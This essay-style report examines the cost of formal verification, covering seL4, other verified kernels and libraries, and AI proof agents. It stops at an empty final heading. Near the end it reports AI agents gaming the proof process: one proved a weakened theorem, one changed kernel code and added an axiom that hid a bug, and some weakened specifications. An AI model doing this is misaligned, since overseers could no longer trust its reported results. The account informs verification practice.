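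The number of properties also depends on how much people decide to prove. In Heiser's example of a sorting function, a weak specification requires only that the output is in order and as long as the input. A better one also requires every number in the output to come from the input, and a complete one requires each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same. This is why he thinks the size of the specification matters more for proof effort than the size of the code.

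Another possible cause of growth is rework. If engineers discover a missing invariant after dealing with half of the operations, they have to revisit those operations. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation* lists as open questions how much effort such late discoveries add and how to estimate the time left on an unfinished proof.

### What changes to seL4 cost

Changes to a proved system are more direct evidence of proof effort than lemmas, because someone had to do the work. In their 2010 article on seL4, Klein and colleagues report that updating the proof after a local code change always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change. These changes were mostly optimisations that didn't alter the kernel's externally visible behaviour. They also say that small optimisations that took about a day to program took two or three days to prove.

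The article gives figures for three larger changes:

| Change | Size | Cost of updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and program | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the proof effort so far |
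| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

Interrupts, page tables and address spaces affect much of the kernel. Adding them required only small changes to the existing invariants but introduced many new ones, which the team had to prove for every operation, including existing ones. This is the n × k mechanism, yet the total effort doesn't look quadratic. If effort grew with the square of the code, adding 37 per cent to the kernel should have added about 88 per cent to the effort. The actual increase was 32 per cent, slightly less than linear growth would give. The team had more experience and better tools by then, which could hide steeper growth, but this is still the best single test of the quadratic claim on a whole system, and it is evidence against the claim.

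Adding reply capabilities, by contrast, increased the code by 5 per cent and the proof effort by 17 per cent, which is more than the roughly 10 per cent that quadratic growth would give. Reply capabilities let the receiver of a message answer its sender. The kernel creates one when the message arrives and deletes it after a single use. Before this change, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The team had to change some of those invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

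No single exponent relates proof effort to code size for both changes. A large feature that mostly leaves existing invariants intact can need less proof effort than its share of the code would suggest, and a small one that breaks them can need several times as much. Before agreeing to a change, a team would therefore do better to list the invariants the change affects than to count its lines of code.

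Even experts find it hard to predict how much proof work a change will need. Gerwin (2015), replying for the seL4 team to a question about how sustainable the proofs were, called prediction "a bit of a black art". He said that many cases are easy, but that a change to something central might invalidate much of the proof. This hadn't happened very often, partly because the team chose changes that suited the way seL4 works. The team also tried out new features without a proof and kept some of them in an experimental version until they were ready to be verified. The record of past changes therefore probably leaves out some that would have needed the most proof work, because nobody went ahead with them.

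A proof also removes some maintenance. Gerwin notes that proved code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a frequent reason to change software. The invariants can also shorten new code. In one case, the team used them to reduce an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### Splitting a system into modules

If proof effort does grow with the square of size, engineers have a strong reason to divide a system into parts. In Heiser's calculation, proving a specification of size S takes S² units of effort. If it can be split into k equal modules that are proved separately, each has size S/k and takes S²/k² units. All k modules together take S²/k, so dividing a system into ten modules would cut the effort to a tenth.

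Heiser calls this vastly oversimplified. The modules won't be equally complex, their combined specifications will almost certainly be larger than the original, and someone has to prove that the modules together satisfy the original specification.

An example shows how much this last step matters. Proving a system of size 10 in one piece takes 100 units of effort, while proving ten modules of size 1 separately takes only 10. But if every module can affect every other, there are 45 pairs. If each pair needs an interface proof that takes 1 unit, the total is 55. If each interface proof takes 2 units, the total is 100 and dividing the system saves nothing.

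For larger systems, the number of interfaces becomes decisive. Here every module still has size 1 and every interface proof costs 1:

| Size of the system | One piece | Modules, every pair interacts | Modules, each interacts with three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 25 |
| 20 | 400 | 210 | 50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,050 | 250 |

Splitting a system into modules roughly halves the proof effort when every pair of modules interacts, but the effort still grows with the square of the system's size. When each module interacts with only three others, the effort grows linearly, and the largest system takes a fortieth of the effort it would take in one piece. So most of the benefit comes from limiting how many other modules each one interacts with.

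This is why Heiser doubts that modules would have made seL4 much easier to verify. The kernel is close to the table's case where every pair interacts, and a large part of the proof effort went into invariants that concern the whole kernel. Heiser says that every supposedly similar but more modular system he has seen gave up some generality or speed. As one of seL4's creators, he has a stake in this view, but it fits the team's experience with reply capabilities.

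The same argument is more encouraging for software that runs on top of seL4. The kernel prevents programs from interfering with one another except through channels that the system's designers allow, so engineers can often examine one program without considering all the others. The small, tightly connected core was difficult to prove, but its proof makes larger systems easier to divide.

### Does ordinary software have the same problem?

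Ordinary software may also take more effort per line as it grows, though the increase is much smaller than a quadratic relation would imply. The best-known estimate comes from COCOMO, a model that the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981. In this model, effort grows as a power of the number of lines. The exponent is 1.05 for small teams on familiar kinds of project, 1.12 for intermediate cases, and 1.20 for software that has to work within tight constraints, such as software built into a machine. A common explanation is that larger projects need more people, who spend more of their time coordinating.

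The estimate that an ordinary kernel of seL4's size would take 4 person-years comes from this model. For the most constrained kind of software, the basic formula for effort in person-months is 3.6 × (thousands of lines)^1.20, which gives about 48 for seL4's 8,700 lines.

Some evidence suggests that even these exponents are too high. QSM, a software estimation company, says its data show productivity rising with project size, including when measured as lines of code per person-month. That would mean an exponent below 1. COCOMO II, Boehm's later version of the model, also allows exponents as low as 0.91 under very favourable conditions.

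But QSM's measure of productivity includes the number of lines of code, so a project with long-winded code looks both larger and more productive. Companies may also give their largest projects to their best teams. Neither problem shows that COCOMO is right, but both make it hard to conclude from QSM's comparison that a given team would work faster on a larger system.

How effort grows with code size is much less certain for proof than for ordinary software. A kernel ten times as large as seL4 would take about 63 person-years to build by ordinary methods if effort grows with an exponent of 1.20, and 40 if it grows linearly. Proving seL4 took about 11 person-years, not counting the development of proof tools. Proving the larger kernel would take 110 person-years if effort grows linearly, about 174 with an exponent of 1.20, and 1,100 with an exponent of 2. If building and proof have the same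 exponent, the proof would take about three times as much effort as building the kernel, as it did for seL4. If the exponent for proof is 2, it would take at least 17 times as much.

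## What did other verified systems cost?

Five other verified systems of roughly seL4's size took between 1.5 and 4 person-years each, compared with 11 for seL4, not counting the work on its tools. Proof probably takes less work than it used to, but the drop is smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the five have much shorter specifications than seL4 and their proofs don't all establish the same properties.

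### Sizes and effort

CompCert is a C compiler, and CertiKOS is a kernel for processors with several cores. SeKVM is a version of Linux's hypervisor, the software that lets several virtual machines share one computer. In *Ironclad Apps*, Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues (2014) describe all the software for a secure server, including a kernel, drivers, cryptographic libraries and four applications. Several of these researchers then worked on IronFleet, two systems that each run on several computers at once. HACL* is a cryptographic library. Atmosphere is a microkernel in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory faults.

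The table gives sizes in thousands of lines. Heiser collected the figures for seL4, CertiKOS, SeKVM and Ironclad on microkerneldude. *Atmosphere* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for the Atmosphere kernel, and *Project Everest* (Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues) gives those for HACL\*. The remaining figures come from the developers' own papers. A dash means there is no separate or reliable figure.

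| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Person-years | Guarantee | Proving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 11, or 20 with tools | Functional correctness | Interactive |
| CompCert (2009) | about 6 | about 4 | about 32 | 3 | Compiled programs behave as their source code allows | Interactive |
| CertiKOS (2016) | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | about 3 | Functional correctness on several cores | Interactive |
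| SeKVM, core only (2021) | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | about 2 | Virtual machines can't read or change each other's data | Interactive |
| Ironclad (2014) | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | – | All software on the server follows the application's specification | Automated |
| IronFleet (2015) | 5.1 | 1.4 | 39 | 3.7 | The systems never give a wrong answer and eventually respond | Automated |
| Atmosphere (2025) | 6.0 | 2.9 | 17.2 | 1.5 | Functional correctness | Automated |
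| HACL* (2026) | 135, generated | – | – | – | Functional correctness, memory safety, some protection against timing attacks | Mostly automated |

The seL4 team proved about 800 lines of code per person-year. The CompCert, CertiKOS and SeKVM teams each proved about 2,000, the IronFleet team 1,400 and the Atmosphere team 4,000. Until Atmosphere, automated projects were not obviously faster than interactive ones. But the IronFleet figure includes time spent developing a new method, while the SeKVM team could build on the layered approach used for CertiKOS.

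Atmosphere's 1.5 person-years cover writing the code as well as verifying it, though Chen and colleagues give about 14 months elsewhere in their paper. The team built the kernel three times. The last version took one person four months, and half of its code came from the previous version, so experience and reuse probably helped a lot.

The effort for HACL* is hard to estimate. *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a slide deck from the OpenSSL Conference, lists three researchers and four PhDs for HACL* and a related library between 2017 and 2024. If all seven people had worked full-time for those eight years, the total would be 56 person-years. They probably spent much less, since a PhD usually takes about four years, but other people also contributed.

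### Why the proof-to-code ratio misleads

Researchers often compare verified systems by their proof-to-code ratio, which is 19 for seL4 and less than 5 for Ironclad. Heiser calls the ratio meaningless, mainly because it ignores how much the specification requires.

In his sorting example, each stricter specification rules out another wrong output, as the input 3, 1, 3 shows:

| Output | In order and of the right length | Contains only numbers from the input | Contains each number as often as the input |
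|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | yes | no | no |
| 1, 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A team that proves every requirement in the table will probably write a longer proof than one that proves only the first column, so its ratio will be worse even though its guarantee is better.

The ratio can also improve because the code gets longer. If a 20-line sorting function needs 200 lines of proof, the ratio is 10. If a more complicated algorithm takes 40 lines and needs 240 lines of proof, the ratio falls to 6, even though the team did more work to prove the same specification.

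Heiser therefore looks at the size of the specification, which is 4,900 lines for seL4, 3,500 for Ironclad, 1,700 for SeKVM and 1,400 for CertiKOS. seL4 has 34 lines of proof per line of specification, compared with 68 for CertiKOS, 14 for SeKVM and 9.5 for Ironclad. He warns that even comparing these ratios is fair only if proofs grow in proportion to the specification. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as SeKVM's, and its proof is 6.9 times as long. If proofs grow with the square of the specification, seL4's proof would be expected to be 8.3 times as long as SeKVM's, so it would be slightly short for its specification.

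This doesn't explain CertiKOS, which has a shorter specification than SeKVM but four times as much proof. Heiser calls this surprising, but cautions against reading too much into so few systems.

Projects also count proof differently. Chen and colleagues report a proof-to-code ratio of 3.32 for Atmosphere, counting 14,300 lines of specification and 5,800 lines of proofs and hints as proof. Without the specification, the ratio would be slightly below 1. But only 2,900 lines of the specification describe what the kernel does for other programs. The rest is presumably mostly invariants and conditions on internal functions, so the table above counts it as proof.

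A team can also lower its ratio by using more computing time. VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines, has a ratio of only 2. Its developers gave the solver more time so that they could write fewer hints. Checking the proof takes 61 minutes on one processor thread, compared with 3.5 minutes for Atmosphere. Chen and colleagues say VeriSMo is arguably also simpler.

The ratio makes even less sense for HACL*. Developers have written about 245,000 lines of source text, which a tool turns into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. The source text contains the program as well as its specification and proof. The developers can also write and prove a general version of an algorithm once and have the tool generate several specialised ones. *Modularity, Code Specialization, and Zero-Cost Abstractions for Program Verification* (2021) reports that such techniques significantly increase productivity.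 The gains come from reuse, so a kernel with only one version of each function would benefit much less.

### What automated proving saves

In interactive proving, a person guides the proof step by step. In automated proving, engineers write down the conditions that must hold before and after each function, together with any invariants. A tool translates the code and these conditions into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether any input could violate the conditions. If the solver proves that none can, nobody has to write out the proof steps. If it can't determine this either way, the engineer adds a hint, such as an intermediate fact that is easier to prove.

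Atmosphere uses Verus, an automated verifier for Rust. In C, two pointers may refer to the same data, so a verifier has to consider everywhere whether a change made through one affects the other. Rust's rules prevent much of this sharing, which makes the verifier's task far smaller. Kernels do need some shared pointers, for instance in linked lists, so Atmosphere attaches a permission to each one. Code may use the pointer only if it holds the permission, which exists only in the proof and can't be copied.

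How engineers organise a proof can matter as much as the solver. NrOS, another kernel verified with Verus, has a page table similar to Atmosphere's, which translates a program's memory addresses into physical ones through four linked levels. Both teams had to prove that adding an address leaves all the others unchanged. The NrOS proof works through the levels one by one and takes about 200 lines. Atmosphere keeps the permissions for all levels in one collection, so its team could state the property directly for every address and prove it in about 30 lines.

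A laptop can check the whole Atmosphere proof in less than 20 seconds, which is faster than compiling the kernel, so engineers can run the verifier after every small change and see within seconds whether they have broken something.

Automation works best when the property to be proved is narrow. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) describes a checker that decides whether a program is safe to run in a sandbox, a restricted area of memory. The researchers had to write only about 20 lines by hand to prove that no program the checker accepts can read outside its sandbox. Earlier versions had accepted unsafe programs because the developers hadn't realised that some of the permitted instructions could change the processor's registers in unexpected ways.

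Solvers have more trouble with structures of unlimited size. A person can prove a fact about lists of any length by induction, showing that it holds for an empty list and stays true whenever the list gets one item longer. Solvers don't do this by themselves. Some earlier projects avoided the problem by simplifying the kernel. In Hyperkernel, a program that opened a file had to choose the file's number itself, because making the kernel search for a free one would have made the proof harder to automate. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* reports proofs of Amazon's cryptographic code that cover only fixed input sizes. The researchers chose sizes that would run every branch of the code, but a fault that appears only at another size could still go undetected.

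### Could a solver prove a kernel like seL4?

In April 2025, Heiser gave automated proving "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon handling something as complex as seL4. He argues that automated tools can handle only fairly simple specifications. He agrees that automation greatly reduces effort when it works, perhaps by a factor of five, though he doesn't treat that number as a prediction.

Atmosphere, published six months later, is the best counterexample so far. Chen and colleagues argue that Atmosphere shows automated verifiers can be practical for such kernels, though they concede that this is still debated. The kernel supports processes, message passing, memory management and capability-based access control. It runs on several processor cores, but only one at a time can execute kernel code. Sending a message and receiving a reply takes 1,058 processor cycles, about the same as seL4's 1,026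 on the same machine.

Heiser could still answer that Atmosphere is simpler. Its top-level specification is about 60 per cent as long as seL4's, although line counts in different languages are only roughly comparable. Its proof of isolation between programs covers one example configuration, while the seL4 security proofs cover a class of configurations. The Atmosphere team expects proofs for other configurations to be similar.

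Atmosphere's proof also leaves more to trust. It assumes that Verus, its solver and the Rust compiler are correct, whereas some versions of seL4 have proofs down to the machine code. The team proved about 6,000 lines of Rust but left about 3,000 unproved, which start the system and control hardware. The proof also assumes about 700 lines of mathematical facts that Verus didn't yet provide, which the team says could be proved later.

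So Heiser's forecast was probably too pessimistic about kernels of this size, but nobody has yet used automated proving to match everything proved about seL4. A fairer test would give both kinds of tool the same kernel and specification.

### Projects that fell short

Verisoft XT, a publicly funded German project, began in 2007, partly to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V hypervisor correct. Hyper-V had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 lines of assembly code, more than ten times as much as seL4. The researchers annotated the existing C code with conditions, which a solver checked automatically. Even with this automation, by 2009 they had proved only about 20 per cent of the code, using about 13,000 lines of annotations.

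The project ended in 2010 without a full proof of Hyper-V, but its researchers completed a proof of a small model hypervisor that ran on a simplified processor.

Ernie Cohen, Wolfgang Paul and Sabine Schmaltz, who had worked on the problem, later explained that the project had verified crucial and tricky parts of Hyper-V, but that nobody had an overall theory of what made a multicore hypervisor correct, even on paper. A hypervisor changes the tables that the processor uses to find memory, while other cores may still be using old entries. Proofs about individual C functions don't show that the whole system is correct unless somebody has also worked out how the code and the processor affect each other. The end of the public funding may also have mattered, but it wouldn't explain why the theory was missing.

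SeKVM's developers got around the size problem by verifying only part of Linux's hypervisor. They moved the code that protects virtual machines into a core of 3,800 lines and proved that the core keeps the machines' data safe even if the rest of the hypervisor misbehaves. This took about two person-years and required only modest changes to Linux.

Another ambitious project, Everest, achieved much, but not all, of what it set out to do. Microsoft Research started it in 2016 to build verified replacements for the software behind secure web connections. Ahman and colleagues report that the team never attempted HTTPS itself, the top layer. It also didn't finish verifying its code for the handshake, in which two computers agree on encryption keys, and proved the design secure only on paper.

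The project spent much of its effort on opportunities that weren't in the original plan. One was a tool that generates proved code for reading network messages. Microsoft has used it since 2021 to check every message that enters or leaves the virtual networks of its Azure cloud. HACL*, another product of Everest, is now in Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. The project was worthwhile even though the whole was incomplete, because each part could be used separately.

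### Amazon's hypervisor

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took a similar approach to SeKVM's. Its Nitro hypervisor also contains device drivers and business logic, and wasn't designed to be verified, so AWS engineers built a small Rust component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, that controls all access to virtual machines' memory and processor state. The rest of the hypervisor determines which machines to create and run, but must call this component for any operation that touches their data.

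Potts, Bourquin and colleagues had recommended a similar approach in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (2014). They argued that developers could secure a million-line system by proving a microkernel and a few trusted components, a few tens of thousands of lines in total. The paper came from two organisations with a stake in seL4, but the Nitro design suggests that at least one large company found the argument convincing.

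*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs in Isabelle. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* puts the total at 330,000 by the time AWS made the engine generally available. The proofs cover functional correctness, memory safety and the isolation of virtual machines. AWS used interactive proving with some automation of its own, so automated verifiers have not replaced proof assistants for this kind of work.

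Amazon Science compares the size of the proof with seL4's, but much of the 330,000 lines is specification of the processor, the code and the security properties, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article about the proof assistant. Amazon Science doesn't give the size of the component's code or the person-years spent on it, so the cost per line is unknown.

Mulligan announced that the component behaves as specified "for all operations", but AWS has since described a narrower scope. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi says the proofs cover the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and that they assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the team still has to add several parts, including the management of attached devices, the virtual interrupt controller and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. The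 rest of the Nitro hypervisor has no such proof. A fault there could still stop a virtual machine from running, but the design should prevent the fault from exposing another customer's data.

### Microsoft's cryptographic library

Microsoft is replacing parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure, with verified Rust code. Its paper *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes complete proofs for two algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA-3. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key and should withstand attacks by quantum computers. SHA-3 computes a short fingerprint of a file or message. Preview versions of Windows already use the verified code.

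Cryptographic code is suited to proof because public standards already define exactly what it should compute. Microsoft's engineers write the specification in Lean, following the standard almost line by line, then run it on official test cases to catch copying errors. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, where AI agents write much of the proof. The programmers don't have to change their code to suit the proof, unlike the seL4 programmers, who had to avoid some features of C.

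Most of SymCrypt is still unproved. Microsoft plans to extend the method to other algorithms, including AES-GCM, which is widely used to encrypt internet traffic. Even for ML-KEM and SHA-3, the proof relies on hand-checked descriptions of some special processor instructions. It also doesn't rule out leaks through timing or other side effects of the hardware, so Microsoft uses a separate tool to search the compiled code for them.

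Microsoft doesn't say how many lines or person-years the proofs took. Cryspen, a company that has verified its own Rust version of ML-KEM, gives some idea of the size (Cryspen, 2025). Its 16,000 lines of Rust became a 28,000-line model in F*, the language used for HACL*. Cryspen combined several kinds of automation, but its engineers still had to write many of the proofs by hand.

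## How much of the cost can AI provers remove?

AI agents can now write almost every line of a large proof and repair most of it when the code changes. In 2026, two researchers using these agents took 102 days to verify a kernel about three quarters as long as seL4. The researchers still had to decide what to prove, design the main abstractions and check that the final theorem meant what they intended. AI probably makes such projects between two and forty times cheaper, depending on the comparison, but nobody has shown that it changes how fast the effort grows with the size of the system.

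### Which parts cost the most?

seL4's 11.5 person-years, not counting tools, divide up as follows:

| Part of the work | Person-years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 | 4% |
| Finding and proving invariants | 6.4 | 56% |
| Rest of the first refinement | 1.6 | 14% |
| Second refinement | 3 | 26% |

If AI did everything except the specifications and the invariants, people would still have 6.9 person-years of work, a saving of only 40 per cent. If it handled the invariants too, only half a person-year would remain, a 23-fold reduction. An AI system that can prove invariants but not think of them would fall somewhere in between. It's hard to say where, because the seL4 team didn't record the time spent thinking of invariants separately from the time spent proving them.

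The table leaves out the cost of repairing the proofs after each change to the code and the cost of reviewing what the team has actually proved.

### Filling gaps in the seL4 proof

Researchers have often tested language models on seL4 by removing the human proof of a single lemma and asking the model to prove the lemma itself. In an early test called Selene, OpenAI's GPT-4 proved 27.06 per cent of 340 selected lemmas.

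Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on other seL4 proofs. It proved 341 of 660 lemmas, or 51.67 per cent. The researchers didn't pick easy lemmas, but tested the model on every lemma in ten files, one for each category of seL4 proof. But the model had up to 256 attempts at each lemma, and with only five it proved 37 per cent. The successful proofs were also short, with about two steps each.

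*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proved 77.6 per cent of a different set of nearly 2,800 lemmas. Its language model generates 128 possible next steps at a time. Isabelle tries each one, and other tools discard any that lead to a false statement. If the search fails, the system passes what remains to Sledgehammer, an older Isabelle tool that calls automatic solvers. Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3 per cent of the lemmas, so about half of the system's success doesn't depend on the language model.

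The system did much worse on long proofs. The human proofs averaged about 3 lines for the lemmas it solved and about 16 for those it failed on. The solved lemmas therefore account for only 36.2 per cent of the lines of human proof. The system solved about 20 per cent of the lemmas whose human proofs were longer than 10 lines.

He and colleagues also estimate that their system would save experts 71.1 per cent of their effort. They got this figure by giving the system the beginning of each human proof and measuring how much of the proof it needed to finish the rest. No expert took part, and a one-line proof counts as much as a hundred-line one. The 36.2 per cent is probably a better guide to the work saved.

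The percentages of lemmas proved in different papers aren't comparable. Selene used lemmas with proofs of at most five lines. When He and colleagues ran Selene's method on their own lemmas, using the newer GPT-4o, it proved only 5.6 per cent.

Computing costs are low compared with salaries. A search with a commercial model cost about $4.10 per lemma. At that price, trying all 29,125 lemmas in the dataset would cost about $120,000, or 4 per cent of what it cost to build and prove seL4. But the best version with a commercial model proved only 52 per cent of a sample of 200 lemmas.

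### Why a new system is harder

According to one of these lemmas, swapping two valid capabilities, the tokens that give programs their rights, leaves no dangling pointers in the kernel's memory if there were none before. The three-step human proof expands the definition of a swap, then applies an earlier lemma about storing a single capability.

By the time a researcher removes this proof, the seL4 team has already done most of the difficult work. It has identified "no dangling pointers" as a useful invariant, worked out which capabilities count as valid, and proved the earlier lemma. It also helps the model that the statement is known to be true. Someone verifying a new kernel may spend days on a lemma before realising that it needs another assumption. Even a benchmark lemma can lack an assumption. He and colleagues found counterexamples during the search for 23 of 241 lemmas that their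 system failed to prove, probably because an assumption was lost when the lemma was extracted from the seL4 files.

Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and earlier lemmas that the human proof had used. On one set of 105 lemmas, the trained model proved 57 with this context and only 24 without it. On a real project, finding the right context is part of the work. In the other system's failed searches, 60 per cent of the rejected steps cited a fact that didn't exist or wasn't available.

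Benchmarks may also cover the wrong kind of software. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says that benchmarks consist almost entirely of sequential programs and omit concurrency and shared memory, which make real systems hard to verify.

### A whole kernel in 102 days

The best evidence on a new system comes from xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify all 6,657 lines of its C and assembly code. Unlike seL4, xv6 contains a file system and device drivers, and several processor cores can run kernel code at once, and xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify.

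The proof starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, so users don't have to trust the compiler. One of the main theorems limits what can appear on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, even if the power fails and the machine restarts. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that anything will appear, and the proofs don't rule out one program learning another's secrets.

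The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof and specification in Rocq. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, with a median length of 13 words. Most were instructions to finish a particular proof, and the researchers used the long ones to settle design questions. The flat-rate subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including the rental of several computers. The agents processed 174 billion input tokens (pieces of text), so paying by use would probably have cost far more.

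If both researchers worked on every one of the 102 days, the project took a little less than one person-year. That is at least 7,000 lines of code per person-year, compared with about 800 for seL4 and 4,000 for Atmosphere, a microkernel in Rust. AI doesn't deserve credit for the whole difference from seL4, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich had verified file systems before and could build on an existing model of the processor and on Iris, a mature framework for proofs about concurrent programs. The comparison with Atmosphere is fairer in this respect, and it shows a gain of only about a factor of two. The true saving is probably larger, because the Atmosphere team had built its kernel twice before and designed it for proof, and xv6 does more.

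### What the researchers still had to do

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at choosing abstractions. The agents described the file system in terms of individual disk blocks, which made every specification long and fragile. The researchers had to insist on concepts such as files and directories before the agents could finish, and had to work out by hand which part of the kernel owns each piece of shared memory at any moment.

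When the researchers didn't fully understand a problem, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. They would then stop it, throw away its work and start again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the kernel took three attempts.

But agents could sometimes help each other when one got stuck. Late in the project, the researchers switched to a more realistic model of memory, in which one core's changes may reach another late. An agent spent about two days failing to adapt the proof of the disk cache. Two other agents then reviewed its design, passing it back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent finished in about two hours. This suggests that AI could eventually handle the invariants, which took the seL4 team the most work. Claude Code can already find, within minutes, most of the invariants for simple protocols between computers,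 according to *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

Changing specifications took the longest, because a change could affect many files. While proving the theorem about `echo`, the researchers kept discovering that their specifications of the kernel were too weak. They went through many rounds of corrections, each taking about an hour. But because proofs took little effort, they could ask an agent to prove a rough draft that they expected to be wrong, then use the point where the proof failed to improve the specification.

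Repairing proofs after changes to the code was much easier. Even a small change moves addresses throughout the compiled kernel, which breaks proofs everywhere. The researchers updated the proof for 26 new versions of xv6. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, partly because a new check in the code had changed a specification. Most of the changes were small, so it's unclear how long repairs would take after a change like seL4's reply capabilities, which affected invariants throughout the kernel.

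### Other programs, and who has checked them

*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) claims a larger saving. Agents wrote and proved security software in Ada/SPARK, which comes with an automated verifier, and this reportedly cut the cost by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. That is the paper's own estimate, and such factors depend heavily on what one thinks the work would have cost without AI.

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, the compression library, which he says an agent wrote and proved with minimal human guidance. The slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) report about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 accepted changes over two months, under Kim Morrison, one of Lean's main developers. Neither source gives the number of hours Morrison spent on it.

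Outsiders can check the proofs more easily than the claimed savings. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the xv6 proof in about 81 minutes, but the figures for the time and money spent on it come from the researchers themselves, and about 9 per cent of their session records are missing. The outside tests of lean-zip described earlier support its proof, but they don't measure how much human work it took.

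### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

A sound checker rejects any nonsense an AI system invents while searching for a proof, so a wrong step only wastes computing time. A model can make 256 attempts and keep one that the checker accepts. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

But a checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In the xv6 project, the agents produced a theorem that was supposed to show that files survive a power failure. It assumed that the machine started with a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, which ruled out any damage from a crash. Rocq accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of that theorem.

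An agent had recorded the problem in its notes, but it was one of many points in a long document that the researchers hadn't read to the end. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive the notes of finished projects and it replied that this one wasn't finished. They have since proved a theorem that starts from the disk as it was when the power failed.

An agent can also make a proof easier by assuming what it can't prove. One agent got stuck on the xv6 function that allocates space for a new file. It changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, and together these hid a bug that the agent hadn't found. Researchers can catch added axioms by having the proof assistant list every axiom the final theorem depends on, which takes 17 of the 81 minutes needed to check xv6. They also have to check that the proof is about the original code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put specifications and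 proofs in separate files because agents had been weakening specifications to make them easier to prove.

Checkers can have bugs too, such as the one behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits found that bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review, so AI may help expose such bugs as well as exploit them. Slides from Lean (2026) recommend comparing several independently written checkers, since a disagreement between them points to a bug in at least one.

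A proof about a machine also needs an accurate model of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences from their model. Some were harmless, but the model assumed that a disk always handles requests in order. The emulated disk sometimes reordered them, so the researchers had to change the model and part of the proof.

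There is still a lot to review. The statement of the theorem about `echo` and similar commands depends on 4,627 lines of the researchers' definitions and about 21,000 lines that describe the processor. Together, these are far shorter than the 1.6 million lines of proof, but the researchers' definitions alone are about 70 per cent as long as the kernel.

### Will proof become routine?

Kleppmann predicts that AI will bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argues that most companies now lose less money from bugs than they would spend on proofs, partly because their users bear much of the cost of the bugs. That changes if proofs become far cheaper. Companies will also need proofs more, because they can't review all the code that AI writes. He expects fully automated proof within a few years.

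His example somewhat overstates the effort that proof takes. He gives half a person-day per line for seL4, but excluding the work on tools, it took a little more than a quarter of a person-day.

De Moura even thinks proof could shorten projects, because companies spend months or years testing and certifying critical software. He expects engineers to rebuild cryptography, databases and compilers with proofs included. As the creator of Lean, he stands to gain if this happens, and some of his claims are too strong. For example, he says a proof can't be gamed, but the agents on xv6 found ways to game proofs.

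The main objection is that specifications, not proofs, limit what people can verify. Both men accept part of this. Kleppmann agrees that the difficulty will move to the specification, but thinks writing one is vastly easier than writing a proof by hand. De Moura suggests that engineers can use a slow, obviously correct program as the specification and have AI prove that a faster one gives the same results.

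seL4's record seems to support Kleppmann, since the specifications took only 4 per cent of the effort. But the team made about 500 changes to them during the first refinement. Much of the work of getting the specifications right therefore appears in the table as proof. The same thing happened with xv6, where the researchers discovered what the specifications had to say by trying to prove things. *The Prover Is the Judge* also reports defects that the verifier couldn't detect, and that people found through tests and by reviewing specifications.

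I expect proof to become routine first for software that already has a precise public standard, such as cryptography and file formats, or for which someone can write a simple, slow version. De Moura's best example is software of this kind, and he concedes that a database would be harder. Kernels still need experts to make many of the important decisions, though far fewer experts than before. When users can't say exactly what they want from a program, cheaper proofs don't solve the main problem.

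### Does AI change how the effort grows?

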